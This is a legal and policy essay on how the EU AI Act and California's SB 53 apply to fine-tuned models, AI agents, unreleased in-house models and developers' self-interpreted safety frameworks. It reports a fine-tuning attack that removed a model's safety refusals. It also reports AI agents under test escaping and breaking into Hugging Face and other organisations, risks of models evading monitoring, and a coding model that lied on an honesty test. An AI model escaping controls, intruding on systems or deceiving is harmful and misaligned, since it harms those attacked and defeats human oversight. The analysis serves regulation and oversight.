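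Critics of compute thresholds point out that a little fine-tuning can change a model greatly. Qi and colleagues showed this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20. Afterwards the model complied with nearly any harmful request. A modification this small would fall below any fraction of training compute that a regulator might plausibly choose as a threshold.

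The consultation draft assumed that, as of April 2025, no downstream modification significantly changed systemic risk. That assumption is hard to reconcile with the experiment, at least for a model whose safety depends on refusing dangerous requests. The final text lists systemic risk as one of three things a significant change can affect. If the Commission looked only at compute, listing systemic risk would have no effect on a modifier like this one.

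There is a reasonable case for leaving most small modifiers alone, because the provider of a model with systemic risk already has to assess and reduce the model's risks and can foresee that customers will fine-tune it. The Commission reserves the modifier's duties for changes that the original provider could not reasonably foresee. It also notes that who counts as the modifier may depend on who controls the model's parameters, for instance when a customer fine-tunes through the developer's service. OpenAI kept that control in the GPT-3.5 experiment. The case is weaker for a model that anyone can download and alter, because its developer can no longer monitor or undo the changes.

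A test of behaviour would detect cheap but drastic changes. The Commission took advice on categorising models from a pool of experts that its Joint Research Centre had assembled, but in the consultation draft it judged benchmarks too immature to support reliable criteria. The final text allows for their use in future. Sun and colleagues describe one proposal, by Burden and colleagues (2025), that would identify general-purpose models by four groups of abilities:

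- attention and search
- comprehension and compositional expression
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning

Such a test is closer to the wording of Article 3(63) than any count of operations. It would also cost a small company more to apply, and somebody would have to choose a pass mark, which is no easier to derive from "significant generality" than the 10^23 threshold.

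### Agents as high-risk systems

The rules for high-risk AI apply to systems, not models, so they apply more directly to agents. The Commission consulted on draft guidelines for classifying these systems from 19 May to 23 June 2026, according to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*. The duties apply only from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

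According to another summary, Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the Commission's draft would classify several AI systems as a single system if they form a larger whole and their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. The same applies to agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. The aim is to stop companies from avoiding the rules by splitting a product.

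A company might sell three agents for recruitment. One extracts qualifications from applications, the next compares them with the job advertisement, and the last writes to the applicants who fall short. The seller might describe each agent as a minor clerical tool, and Article 6 exempts some systems that perform a narrow procedural or preparatory task. But together the agents reject people for jobs, and employment is one of the Act's high-risk areas.

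This reading fits the ordinary meaning of the words. People ordinarily call a set of connected programs a system, and under Article 6 it already matters whether a system materially influences the outcome of a decision. The draft therefore applies conditions already in the Act, and preventing circumvention is an additional reason to do so. It also leaves the boundary between models and systems unchanged, since it combines systems into a larger system and does not turn an agent into a model.

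The reading is harder to apply when a customer buys the three agents from different suppliers and connects them itself. The Act defines a system's intended purpose by what its provider intended, and perhaps none of these suppliers intended their agent for recruitment. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The Commission should rely on that article to hold the customer responsible. Treating each supplier as the provider of a combination it never planned would extend the Act.

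Adding a human to the process does not change the classification either. A hiring system has the same purpose even if a recruiter approves every rejection, and the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. If oversight removed a system from the high-risk class, companies would avoid the other requirements by meeting that one. Similarly, the Commission does not accept a provider's safeguards as grounds for removing a model from the systemic-risk class, because the provider must keep assessing and reducing the risks that remain.

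The draft is narrow in places. Mondaq reports that the Commission resisted pressure to widen the high-risk class and would exclude most smart-home appliances that serve comfort or convenience. It would include software that makes a gas appliance burn more efficiently, because a failure could cause a fire, an explosion or carbon monoxide poisoning. The legislature amended the definition of a safety component after the consultation closed but kept the part about dangerous failures, so the gas appliance example should still hold.

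### Agents that deal with people

Article 50 requires providers to make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious. This duty applies to systems intended to interact "directly" with people. The Commission adopted final guidelines on this article on 20 July 2026, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* reports, two weeks before the duty took effect.

An agent that calls a restaurant to book a table interacts directly with whoever answers, just as a chatbot does with its user. Article 50 does not limit the disclosure duty to the customer who started the agent, so covering the call applies the existing rule to a new case. An agent that negotiates only with another company's agent falls outside the rule because no person takes part.

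Agents also affect people they never contact. For example, an agent might buy the last tickets for a concert, leaving none for the people behind it in the queue. If an official counted this as direct interaction, the word "directly" would no longer exclude anything. An agent that fills in a web form for a clerk to read the next day falls between this case and direct contact. Deciding whether the delay matters would make the term more precise.

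### Guidelines that do not bind providers

The guidelines on general-purpose AI models do not bind providers, but the Commission "will base its enforcement action" on them (paragraph 9). That action can include fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million, and one with a turnover of €100 million up to €15 million, or 15% of its turnover.

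The disclaimer is legally accurate, since the Commission has to show a breach of the Act itself before it fines anyone. But few companies will risk a fine to avoid duties, such as documentation, that cost much less. How much "not binding" helps them in practice therefore depends on whether the AI Office will consider evidence before it starts a case. Paragraph 20 gives them something specific to cite, but a modifier just over the one-third threshold can cite only the word "indicative" and a general promise to assess each case individually.

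The Act gives providers a formal way to contest systemic-risk status, with a right to be heard and a reasoned decision. The guidelines describe no similar procedure for a company that disputes whether its model is general-purpose.

The companies that benefit from the one-third rule, or from leaving out a parent model's training, have no reason to challenge these lenient readings in court. The Commission can correct these readings itself. For example, it could restore the draft's rule on combined training compute without waiting for the legislature, since Article 51 already counts operations cumulatively. The Commission has committed to reviewing the guidelines in light of experience, new technology and the Court's rulings, and it invites researchers and civil society to contribute to future consultations.

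## Whether the EU AI Act covers models that were never released

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during security tests, and in September Google reported similar intrusions by a Gemini model. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, including loss of control, but most of these duties apply only if a company places a model on the market. Lawyers, members of the European Parliament and the European Commission disagree about whether the Act covers a model that a company has only tested or used in-house.

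Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies cannot assume that keeping a model in-house puts it outside the EU AI Act. She points out that OpenAI found an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face attack.

### The first requests for information

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. The date of 29 August given in an article on Mondaq must be wrong, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the Commission had sent the requests that week.

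TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports Commissioner Henna Virkkunen as saying that about ten developers of the most advanced models received questions about safety and about 20 companies received questions about copyright. Euractiv reports that more than 30 companies received the copyright questions. The safety questions covered protection against theft, access for outside evaluators and the monitoring of models after release. A company could answer all of them for the models it already sold, so they did not test whether the Act covers unreleased models.

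Press reports in October linked these requests to the summer's incidents, but Virkkunen later told journalists in Lisbon that the August requests had been general. She said that on the previous Friday, 6 November, the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the incidents (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). The Office asked how many incidents there had been, what kinds had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them and how the companies had changed their practices, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*.

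Virkkunen added that companies must always report such incidents. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission had already acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a report the Act required about an escape from testing in May. A company owes a report only if the Act covers the model involved, so the Commission is already acting as if the Act covers unreleased models.

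### What the Act provides

A company owes the duties of a model provider only if its model meets the definition of a general-purpose AI model and the company places it on the EU market. Article 2(1) sets the second condition. For AI systems, it also offers an alternative, "putting into service", which Article 3(11) defines to include supplying a system for the company's "own use" in the EU. The legislature did not extend this alternative to models.

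Three exclusions protect research:

- Article 3(63) leaves out of the definition models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market".
- Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development activity on systems and models before a company markets them or puts them into service.
- Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that someone developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development.

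Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research, which is exempt only until the product reaches the market or enters service. A company developing its next product therefore cannot claim the scientific research exemption in Article 2(6) just because scientists do the work.

Article 2(8) ends, "Testing in real world conditions shall not be covered by that exclusion." Article 3(57) defines such testing as temporarily testing an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather reliable data and check that the system complies with the Act.

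Recital 97 covers in-house use in more detail than any article. A company that builds its own model into its own AI system and then markets that system or puts it into service counts as having placed the model on the market. The recital then exempts purely internal processes and states that models with systemic risk should "always" be covered.

Finally, some provisions cover more than the sale of a model. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to address risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of those models. Recitals 114 and 115 refer to measures throughout a model's lifecycle, and recital 114 calls for evaluations, "in particular" before a model first reaches the market.

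### The argument for coverage

The Commission's case has three premises:

1. Providers must address systemic risks throughout a model's lifecycle, including risks from its development.
2. A model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, the long first stage of training that gives it its general abilities.
3. A model that a company is testing has already been through that run.

The Commission concludes that the duties already apply during testing. It told Soares that they apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement".

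The word "development" in Article 55 gives the first premise a basis in binding text, though "lifecycle" comes from the recitals. The second premise comes from the Commission's non-binding guidelines. Its starting point is sensible, since a developer may run many small experiments before committing most of its computing power to one model. The third premise is true of almost any model worth testing.

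The conclusion follows only if the duties also begin when the lifecycle begins. A doctor has to consider a new patient's whole medical history, but had no duty to the patient before they met. Similarly, a company that places a model on the market might have to show that it dealt with risks from the model's development, even if it had no such duty during development.

Article 52 gives the Commission better support. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the condition for high-impact capabilities, or of learning that the condition "will be met". According to Recital 112, developers allocate computing power in advance, so they can know before training ends that a model will cross the compute threshold. It would be odd to require notice about a model still in training if the Act did not cover any model until its release.

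But the words "will be met" would have some effect even on the narrower reading. Suppose a company already has a model on the market that was trained with 9 × 10^24 operations, and begins further training that it knows will take the model past the 10^25 threshold. Article 52 can apply to that company without applying to one whose first model is still in training. The word "development" in Article 55 would also have some effect, because companies keep developing models after they start selling them.

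### The argument against coverage

Opponents argue that a model a company is still developing, and has not yet marketed, is not a general-purpose AI model under Article 3(63). It therefore cannot be a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, since that class contains only models that meet the definition. On this reading, the word "always" in recital 97 applies only to models in that class, not to every dangerous model.

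Articles 2(8) and 2(1) also exclude models that were never released. Article 2(8) exempts testing, and Article 2(1) applies the Act only if a company places the model on the market. Under *Nilsson*, the recitals about a model's lifecycle cannot override the wording of these articles.

Soares quotes Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, who calls the Act "product legislation" built around concepts such as placing on the market and sees no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, and three other members argued that current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase", according to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, an AFP report in The New Indian Express. Benifei also told Soares that the Office can restrict or recall dangerous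 models, but he was referring to models "placed on the EU market".

A negotiator's statement two years later is weak evidence of what the whole legislature adopted, and these four members were also campaigning for new liability rules. Their statement counts for more under the notice test, because if the lead negotiator reads the Act this way, a developer could reasonably have done the same.

One reply to the opponents is that Article 3(63) excludes models only while a company uses them for research, development or prototyping. An in-house model that handles a company's payroll is used for ordinary work, so the exclusion does not obviously apply to it. Recital 97 supports this reply by limiting the exclusion to models used for the "sole purpose" of these activities. The payroll model may therefore fall within the definition, but the company has a provider's duties only once it places the model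 on the market.

### Whether an escape changes the answer

Commission officials have also described a narrower position. An unnamed official told Euronews that "we won't enforce in the testing phase" but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market (Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026)). Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told AFP that the Commission can enforce the Act "starting from the testing phase" after a loss of control that affects the internal market.

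These statements are consistent with the lifecycle reading if the duties apply from pre-training and the Commission chooses to act only on serious cases, as a regulator may. But if the Act applies only once a model escapes its test, the company has no duties before then, including any duty to prevent the escape. The Commission could then penalise the company only for what it did afterwards, such as failing to report the incident.

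Under the Act, placing a model on the EU market means supplying it commercially, so affecting that market is not enough. An agent's owner does not supply the model to a company that the agent breaks into. If any effect on the market were enough, the words "supply" and "commercial activity" would no longer exclude anything. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that it was "a bit of a stretch" to say that an escaping agent had been put into service.

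According to Bot Mutiny, the Commission compares the incidents to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Such an escape is a good reason to have safety rules for laboratories, but it would not justify applying a law on the sale of vaccines to the virus, even if many of the people who fell ill had bought vaccines.

The limit on real-world testing also seems a poor fit for the Anthropic and OpenAI incidents. Article 3(57) describes testing that somebody carries out to gather data, and neither company planned a test on outside systems. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that Anthropic's tests had an internet connection because of a configuration mistake, while OpenAI's agent found an unknown flaw in software that connected its test environment to the internet. A company that knowingly let an agent work on other people's websites would come closer to meeting the definition.

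Even then, the company would only lose the exemption in Article 2(8). Under Article 2(1), the Act would still apply only if the company placed the model on the market or, if the agent counts as a system, put that system into service.

### Four kinds of unreleased model

A model that has never left a company may be an update to a product, a future product, part of a service or a research tool. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) likewise finds several possible routes to coverage under Article 2(1) and weighs them against the research exclusions. The derivation, deletion and notice tests give different results for each kind of model:

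| Unreleased model | Does coverage follow from the text? | Do the conditions still exclude something? | Could a careful reader expect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update to a model on sale | Yes, if it is the same model | Yes | Yes, since the 2025 guidelines |
| Model meant for later sale | No, given Article 3(63) | Hardly, for the most capable models | Only by trusting the Commission over the text |
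| Model used in-house to provide a service | Only with help from recital 97 | Yes | In part |
| Pure research model | No | No, for the most capable models | No |

Suppose a company has sold a model in the EU since March and tests a version with further training in July. The exclusions in Articles 3(63) and 2(8) end when a company places a model on the market, so they can cover the July version only if it is a new model. Under the Commission's guidelines, everything a provider does to a model after its large pre-training run is part of that model's lifecycle and does not create a new model.

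Of the four kinds of model, the Commission's case is strongest for this one. The Act leaves that question open, so somebody has to settle it. The Commission's answer still gives the exclusions an effect, because they exempt models produced by new pre-training runs. Developers could also read that answer a year before the incidents.

The company could argue that it never supplied the July version to anyone, because under EU product law a manufacturer places individual products on the market, not types of product. It could also point out that later training can transform a model. Under the one-third rule, another company that changed the model heavily enough would have created a new model, but the original provider never does, however much it changes the model. The Commission can defend this difference, because the original provider already has the duties and outsiders need a separate test.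 But a court might not accept that an update is the same model when it keeps little of the original's behaviour.

Article 2(8) exempts testing only before a model goes on sale. Scannell told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, which is too broad for a model already on sale. An official who exempted all testing would ignore the words "prior to" and narrow the Act without saying so.

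The answer may differ between the models involved in the incidents. Anadolu Agency (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reported that these were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. A regulator would need to know which of these Anthropic had placed on the EU market by the time of each test, and whether the internal model shared a pre-training run with one of them.

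**A model meant for later sale.** Here the company has completed a new pre-training run and plans to release the model in December. The drafters described this stage when they excluded models used for development "before they are placed on the market". If the duties began with pre-training, the exclusion would not protect any model on course to pose systemic risk. It would still protect less capable models, but nothing in the article limits it to them.

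A more modest reading avoids this conflict. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told AFP that developers must "have addressed" safety risks by the time a model reaches the market. On this view, the company may have to evaluate and secure the model during the summer to comply in December. If it releases the model without having done so, it is in breach from the moment of release. Recital 97 supports this reading, since the research exclusion does not affect the duty to comply once a company places the resulting model on the market.

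This reading gives effect to both the exclusion and the provisions on development, but it leaves a serious practical gap. If the model escapes in July and the company then abandons it, the company never breaches the duties for models, although the public faced the same danger. A reader cannot close this gap by treating an abandoned model as a marketed one.

Suppose an insurer trains a general-purpose model, keeps it on its own servers in Paris and uses it to decide customers' claims. Nobody outside the insurer can use the model directly, but the insurer still doesn't qualify for Recital 97's exemption for internal processes, because the model may be essential to the service and affects people's rights.

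Losing the exemption is again not enough by itself, but under the recital the insurer also counts as having placed its model on the market, because it built the model into an AI system and put that system into service for its own use in the EU. The Commission's guidelines go a little further and treat essential internal use as an example of placing a model on the market.

This rule appears only in a recital, but Article 3(10) requires "supply". A reader can reconcile the two by treating the insurer as supplying the model for use as part of its service. This is a looser but possible sense of "supply", and it would still exclude a purely internal tool. A lawyer who read the recital would have had some warning that the Act might be read this way.

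The argument weakens as the model's work moves further from the customer. If the model only writes software that employees check and sell, customers receive the software but not the use of the model. Whether the model is "essential" then depends on whether the company could manage without it. A Californian developer that uses a system only in California has not put it into service in the EU, even if it sells the resulting product there, so the Commission would have to show that selling the product also counts as supplying the model.

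Article 2(6) excludes a model that a university builds only to study how neural networks learn, however capable it is. If the Act covered such a model because it might escape, Article 2(6) would have no effect on the most capable models. The word "always" in recital 97 cannot justify covering it either, for the reason given above.

A company's label for its model does not determine whether the Act covers it. If OpenAI's "internal-only research model" also helped build commercial products, its purpose was not solely scientific, and it could be grouped with models meant for later sale or with those used in-house for a service. If it shared a pre-training run with a model already on sale, the Commission could treat it as a version of that model. The answer to the AI Office's question about which models caused the incidents may therefore matter more than the answers to its questions about the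 damage.

### How California dealt with internal use

SB 53 avoids much of this dispute because it applies to any developer that has trained, or started to train, a frontier model, whether or not the model is released. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million, including its affiliates' revenue, must also publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the developer manages catastrophic risk from "the internal use of its frontier models", including the risk that a model gets around the controls on it.

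The developer must also describe how it reviews its safeguards before it deploys a model or decides to "use it extensively internally", and how it protects the parameters of unreleased models. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. An official can therefore apply these duties to an unreleased frontier model without extending the statute.

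The statute's term "extensively" is vague, so a developer could claim that a model used by a small research team does not qualify. The rules on reporting incidents are narrower than the rules on frameworks. A loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. If an agent broke into a company's servers but physically harmed nobody, the incident would have to qualify in another way, for instance because the agent deceived its developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

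SB 53's wording cannot show what the EU's legislature meant, because California adopted it in 2025, a year after the EU adopted the AI Act. The phrase "own use" in the AI Act's rule for systems is better evidence, because it shows that the drafters knew how to cover in-house use but did not do so for models.

### What a court would have to decide

By early December 2026, the Commission had announced no finding that OpenAI or Anthropic broke the AI Act over these incidents, and no EU court had ruled on the issue. ECO reports that when Virkkunen was asked in November what would follow, she said the Commission always starts by requesting information and could also open investigations. A non-profit has sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the attack on Hugging Face, a suit OpenAI calls "completely without merit". That case was brought under California's computer crime law, so it will not decide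 what the AI Act means.

An EU case could begin with a fine for breaching Article 55, or earlier, with a fine for refusing to answer the Commission's questions about an unreleased model. According to Mondaq, Article 91 lets the Commission demand the information it needs to check compliance with the duties for general-purpose models. The company could argue that the Act does not cover the unreleased model, so it has no such duties for it. The EU courts can cancel, reduce or increase a fine under the Act.

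The judges would first have to decide whether the tested model was the same model as one the company had already placed on the EU market. If it was, they could uphold the Commission's position without deciding when a lifecycle begins for any other model. If it was not, they would have to answer the harder question of whether a company can have duties under Article 55 for a model that Article 3(63) excludes from its definition because the model is still in development.

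Timing could complicate a case about the July incidents. The duties for providers had applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). A company could argue that the Commission may not fine it for what happened in July. The Commission would find it easier to pursue a company for failing to report or correct the problem after 2 August.

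The Commission may also decide not to bring a case. An EU official admitted to AFP that the bloc might hesitate to use its full powers against American companies, because Europe depends on their technology. The companies also have reasons to avoid a ruling, because one that upheld the lifecycle reading would bind them for every later model. If both sides prefer to settle the matter through questions and answers, the Commission's reading could govern how developers test their models for years before a judge considers it.

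## When developers interpret their own safety frameworks

A developer that interprets its own safety framework has a reason to decide that a rule does not apply, because it would bear the burden of complying. A strict reading can delay a product while competitors release theirs. The developer is therefore more likely to narrow a rule than to extend it, which a regulator may be tempted to do. It might exempt a model or drop a duty while claiming only to be reading the text.

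The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tracks how AI companies keep their safety commitments. Its account of recent cases, Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Karnofsky said the original policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to those capabilities could have forced Anthropic to slow down. He did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure.

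When a developer decides a safeguard is unnecessary, the people it would have protected have little chance to object, as with a regulator's lenient guideline. With a developer, they may never even learn of the decision.

### When a framework becomes a duty

Until recently, a developer that misread its own framework broke only a promise. That changed for the largest developers on 1 January 2026, when the California Legislature's *SB 53* took effect. They must now write, implement and publish a framework for their frontier models. They must also comply with it and review it at least once a year, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*.

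The law leaves most of a framework's content to the developer. An analysis for the California State Assembly called this a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. A developer can also change its framework, but it must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days. A developer that regrets a commitment can lawfully drop it this way, so it has little excuse for dropping it through interpretation.

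### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software and carries out long computing tasks. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, says this was the first launch OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. But the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cybersecurity tests, so OpenAI could not rule it out and treated the model as "High" as a precaution.

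The consequences of that classification depend on a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which describes two risks of High cybersecurity capability. The first is that attackers could automate and scale up their operations. The second is that, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction), the capability might let a model escape the monitoring and other controls that OpenAI relies on to manage every other risk.

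The next column lists the safeguards. One line, which does not mention autonomy, requires High-standard safeguards against misalignment (a model causing harm by acting on its own) "for large-scale internal deployment".

Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project alleged OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards and had therefore broken SB 53. OpenAI had already written in a system card note that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cybersecurity capability occurs together with long-range autonomy, and that it would make this clearer in future versions. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not shown such autonomy in "proxy evaluations", that internal experts had confirmed this, and that OpenAI was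 confident it had complied with the law.

Nolan's report presents the dispute as being about the model's release, but the disputed line concerns large-scale use inside OpenAI. So a court would also need to know how widely OpenAI's staff were using the model.

### Clarification or added condition

OpenAI's reading has some basis in the text. Under the framework, staff should work out how a harm could occur and then choose safeguards that address it. The only misalignment risk in the cybersecurity row requires autonomy, so safeguards against misalignment would seem unnecessary for a model without it.

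Two other passages count against OpenAI's reading. A second table covers abilities that the company is still studying. For long-range autonomy, it requires a "misalignment" safeguards report if a model is High in any main category. This probably applies only to models with long-range autonomy, since otherwise it would also cover every model rated High for biology, and the biology row lists no misalignment safeguards. But if autonomous models need that report anyway, the separate line in the cybersecurity row adds little on OpenAI's reading. This deletion test is not conclusive, because drafters repeat themselves and the second table lists only "potential" responses.

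The other passage is in an appendix on how to show that safeguards against a misaligned model are good enough. A developer can do this by supporting any of several claims, the first of which is that the model lacks autonomous capability. The suggested evidence is evaluations showing that the model cannot act autonomously in the way OpenAI fears. A lack of autonomy is therefore one way to meet the requirement, whereas OpenAI treats it in its note as a reason why the requirement never applied.

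The difference determines who has the burden of proof. If the requirement applied, OpenAI had either to show that the model lacked autonomy or to support one of the other claims. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust evaluations for long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a test of command-line tasks. It also admitted that its monitoring of internal use, which reviews the model's actions afterwards, would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment.

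The evidence about the model itself was mixed. OpenAI's cybersecurity tests suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and a US government testing centre observed the model still producing new findings after tens of hours of work. But the model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios in a test by Irregular, a security company. The framework's demanding definition of long-range autonomy requires a model to be able to carry out something like an entire cyberattack without direction, so OpenAI may well have been right about what the model could do.

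Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, wrote on X that the text did not look ambiguous to him. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, and added that OpenAI's position failed even on OpenAI's own reading. He argued that OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, so it should have treated the model's autonomy the same way. This is a fair use of the symmetry test, although the framework sets no "High" level for autonomy.

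The critics overstate how clear the text is, but their reading is better than OpenAI's. OpenAI's reading moves a condition from the description of a risk into the list of safeguards, and the appendix already deals with models that lack autonomy. OpenAI knows what it meant, but outsiders could rely only on what it had published, and its note cites no record from the time of drafting. ASME's boiler-code committees may announce an intended meaning only if they also approve a revision of the text, whereas OpenAI announced the meaning at once and left the revision for later.

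OpenAI published its reading, which allowed critics to dispute it. But it presented the reading as a clarification, without acknowledging that it was narrower.

Nobody has settled whether OpenAI broke the law. In February the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, according to Nolan. Prosecutors would also have to show that the Preparedness Framework is the document SB 53 obliges OpenAI to follow, and they might struggle to show that it required anything specific. Months earlier, Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) had concluded that it did not guarantee any risk-mitigation practice, in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*.

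### Exceptions at xAI and Google

Gallagher describes a simpler case at Elon Musk's company xAI. Its August 2025 framework prohibited deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. The company said the threshold did not apply because the model was designed for coding.

On this account, xAI added an exception that its rule did not contain, much as the park attendant did when he let in the baker's van. The rule's purpose does not justify the exception either. Gallagher notes that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with models that act as agents, as coding models often do. Drew's report for the news site The Information reached the same conclusion in its headline, *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*. Because SB 53 was not yet in force, xAI broke its own promise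 but did not violate that law.

Google's case is about whether an update counts as a new model. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer on hard problems. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When The Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied.

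That answer does not address the condition in Google's framework, which depends on performance. A score almost three times as high looks like a material increase, whichever model produced it. Google later added that it had run further safety evaluations before the launch. If so, it may have kept its promise to evaluate the model, despite giving a poor reason for thinking it did not have to.

### Anthropic's open change

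Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy by rewriting it. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to apply specified safeguards or pause if a model reached a specified capability. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause development when Anthropic could not meet its safety thresholds. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that Anthropic could not make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

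Gallagher considers this the most important of the cases because current law cannot prevent it. The analysts Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. Gallagher also objects that, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate and much thinner document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy the law. Anthropic's more detailed policy is therefore voluntary. The framework, which has legal force, defines levels of risk but, in Gallagher's account, attaches no binding safeguards to them.

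Anthropic's decision to drop the pause commitment may do more harm than anything OpenAI did with one line of a table. But anyone can compare the old and new versions, see that the commitment is gone and judge the reason given. If Anthropic had kept the wording and decided each time that its models fell just short of the threshold, outsiders would have kept relying on a protection that no longer existed.

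### Checks on a developer's reading

Dated versions with a list of changes make this comparison possible. OpenAI's framework has both, with twelve entries explaining what changed from the first version. A developer that discovers an ambiguity before a release can correct the text, add an entry and then release the model. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have done this even if its rules were unclear. A correction published the day before a launch would look self-serving, but readers could see the date and judge whether it was.

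Written reasons help most with borderline decisions. They should quote the disputed words, state the reading the company rejected and give the evidence for each condition. OpenAI's system card comes close to this on cybersecurity, explaining three tests, their weaknesses and why the results led to caution. On autonomy, it gives a few sentences and names one substitute test. Answering the rival reading in writing would have required OpenAI to address its own appendix.

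Who interprets a framework also matters. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff resolves doubts about whether the framework covers a model. The company's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the group's members for one-year terms, can reject their advice and can decide without them. The board of directors can reverse leadership's decisions. Leadership therefore controls both the launch and, normally, the interpretation of the rules that might delay it. A group outside the product team would be more independent if leadership could not replace its members at will or release the model before they had answered.

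Outside auditors are further removed from the product, and Illinois's SB 315 will require annual audits from 2028. The value of these audits depends on whether auditors may question the company's interpretation of its framework. An auditor who accepted OpenAI's reading would examine only the evidence about autonomy, while one who rejected it would ask for the missing safeguards report. Auditors should also apply the version of the framework in force when the company deployed the model, or a later amendment could excuse an earlier breach. An annual audit may come months after a dangerous model is deployed.

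An audit also cannot improve a weak framework. Gallagher expects that Anthropic would pass an audit against its compliance framework because the company wrote the framework to be easy to satisfy.

### Whether developers need the last word

Developers can reply that they know their models best and that the technology changes too fast for outsiders to manage. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, has said that SB 53's lack of prescribed standards is arguably a strength for this reason. This argument supports letting developers write and revise their frameworks, but it gives much less support to letting them decide what the published words mean, because expertise in training models does not make anyone better at interpreting a text. Developers can also change their rules more easily than any regulator can. The Commission has to wait for the legislature to amend the AI Act's definitions, whereas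 OpenAI's leadership can approve a new version of its framework by itself.

A harder objection is that strict reading punishes the companies that promise most, since a developer with an empty framework has nothing to breach. Mowshowitz, who thinks OpenAI did break its framework, concedes that a penalty would punish it for making good commitments and for admitting that it had not met them. The fines are too small to matter much either way, since $1 million is little to a company that Gallagher reports was valued at $730 billion. But a finding that a company broke the law could still lead its competitors to write vaguer promises.

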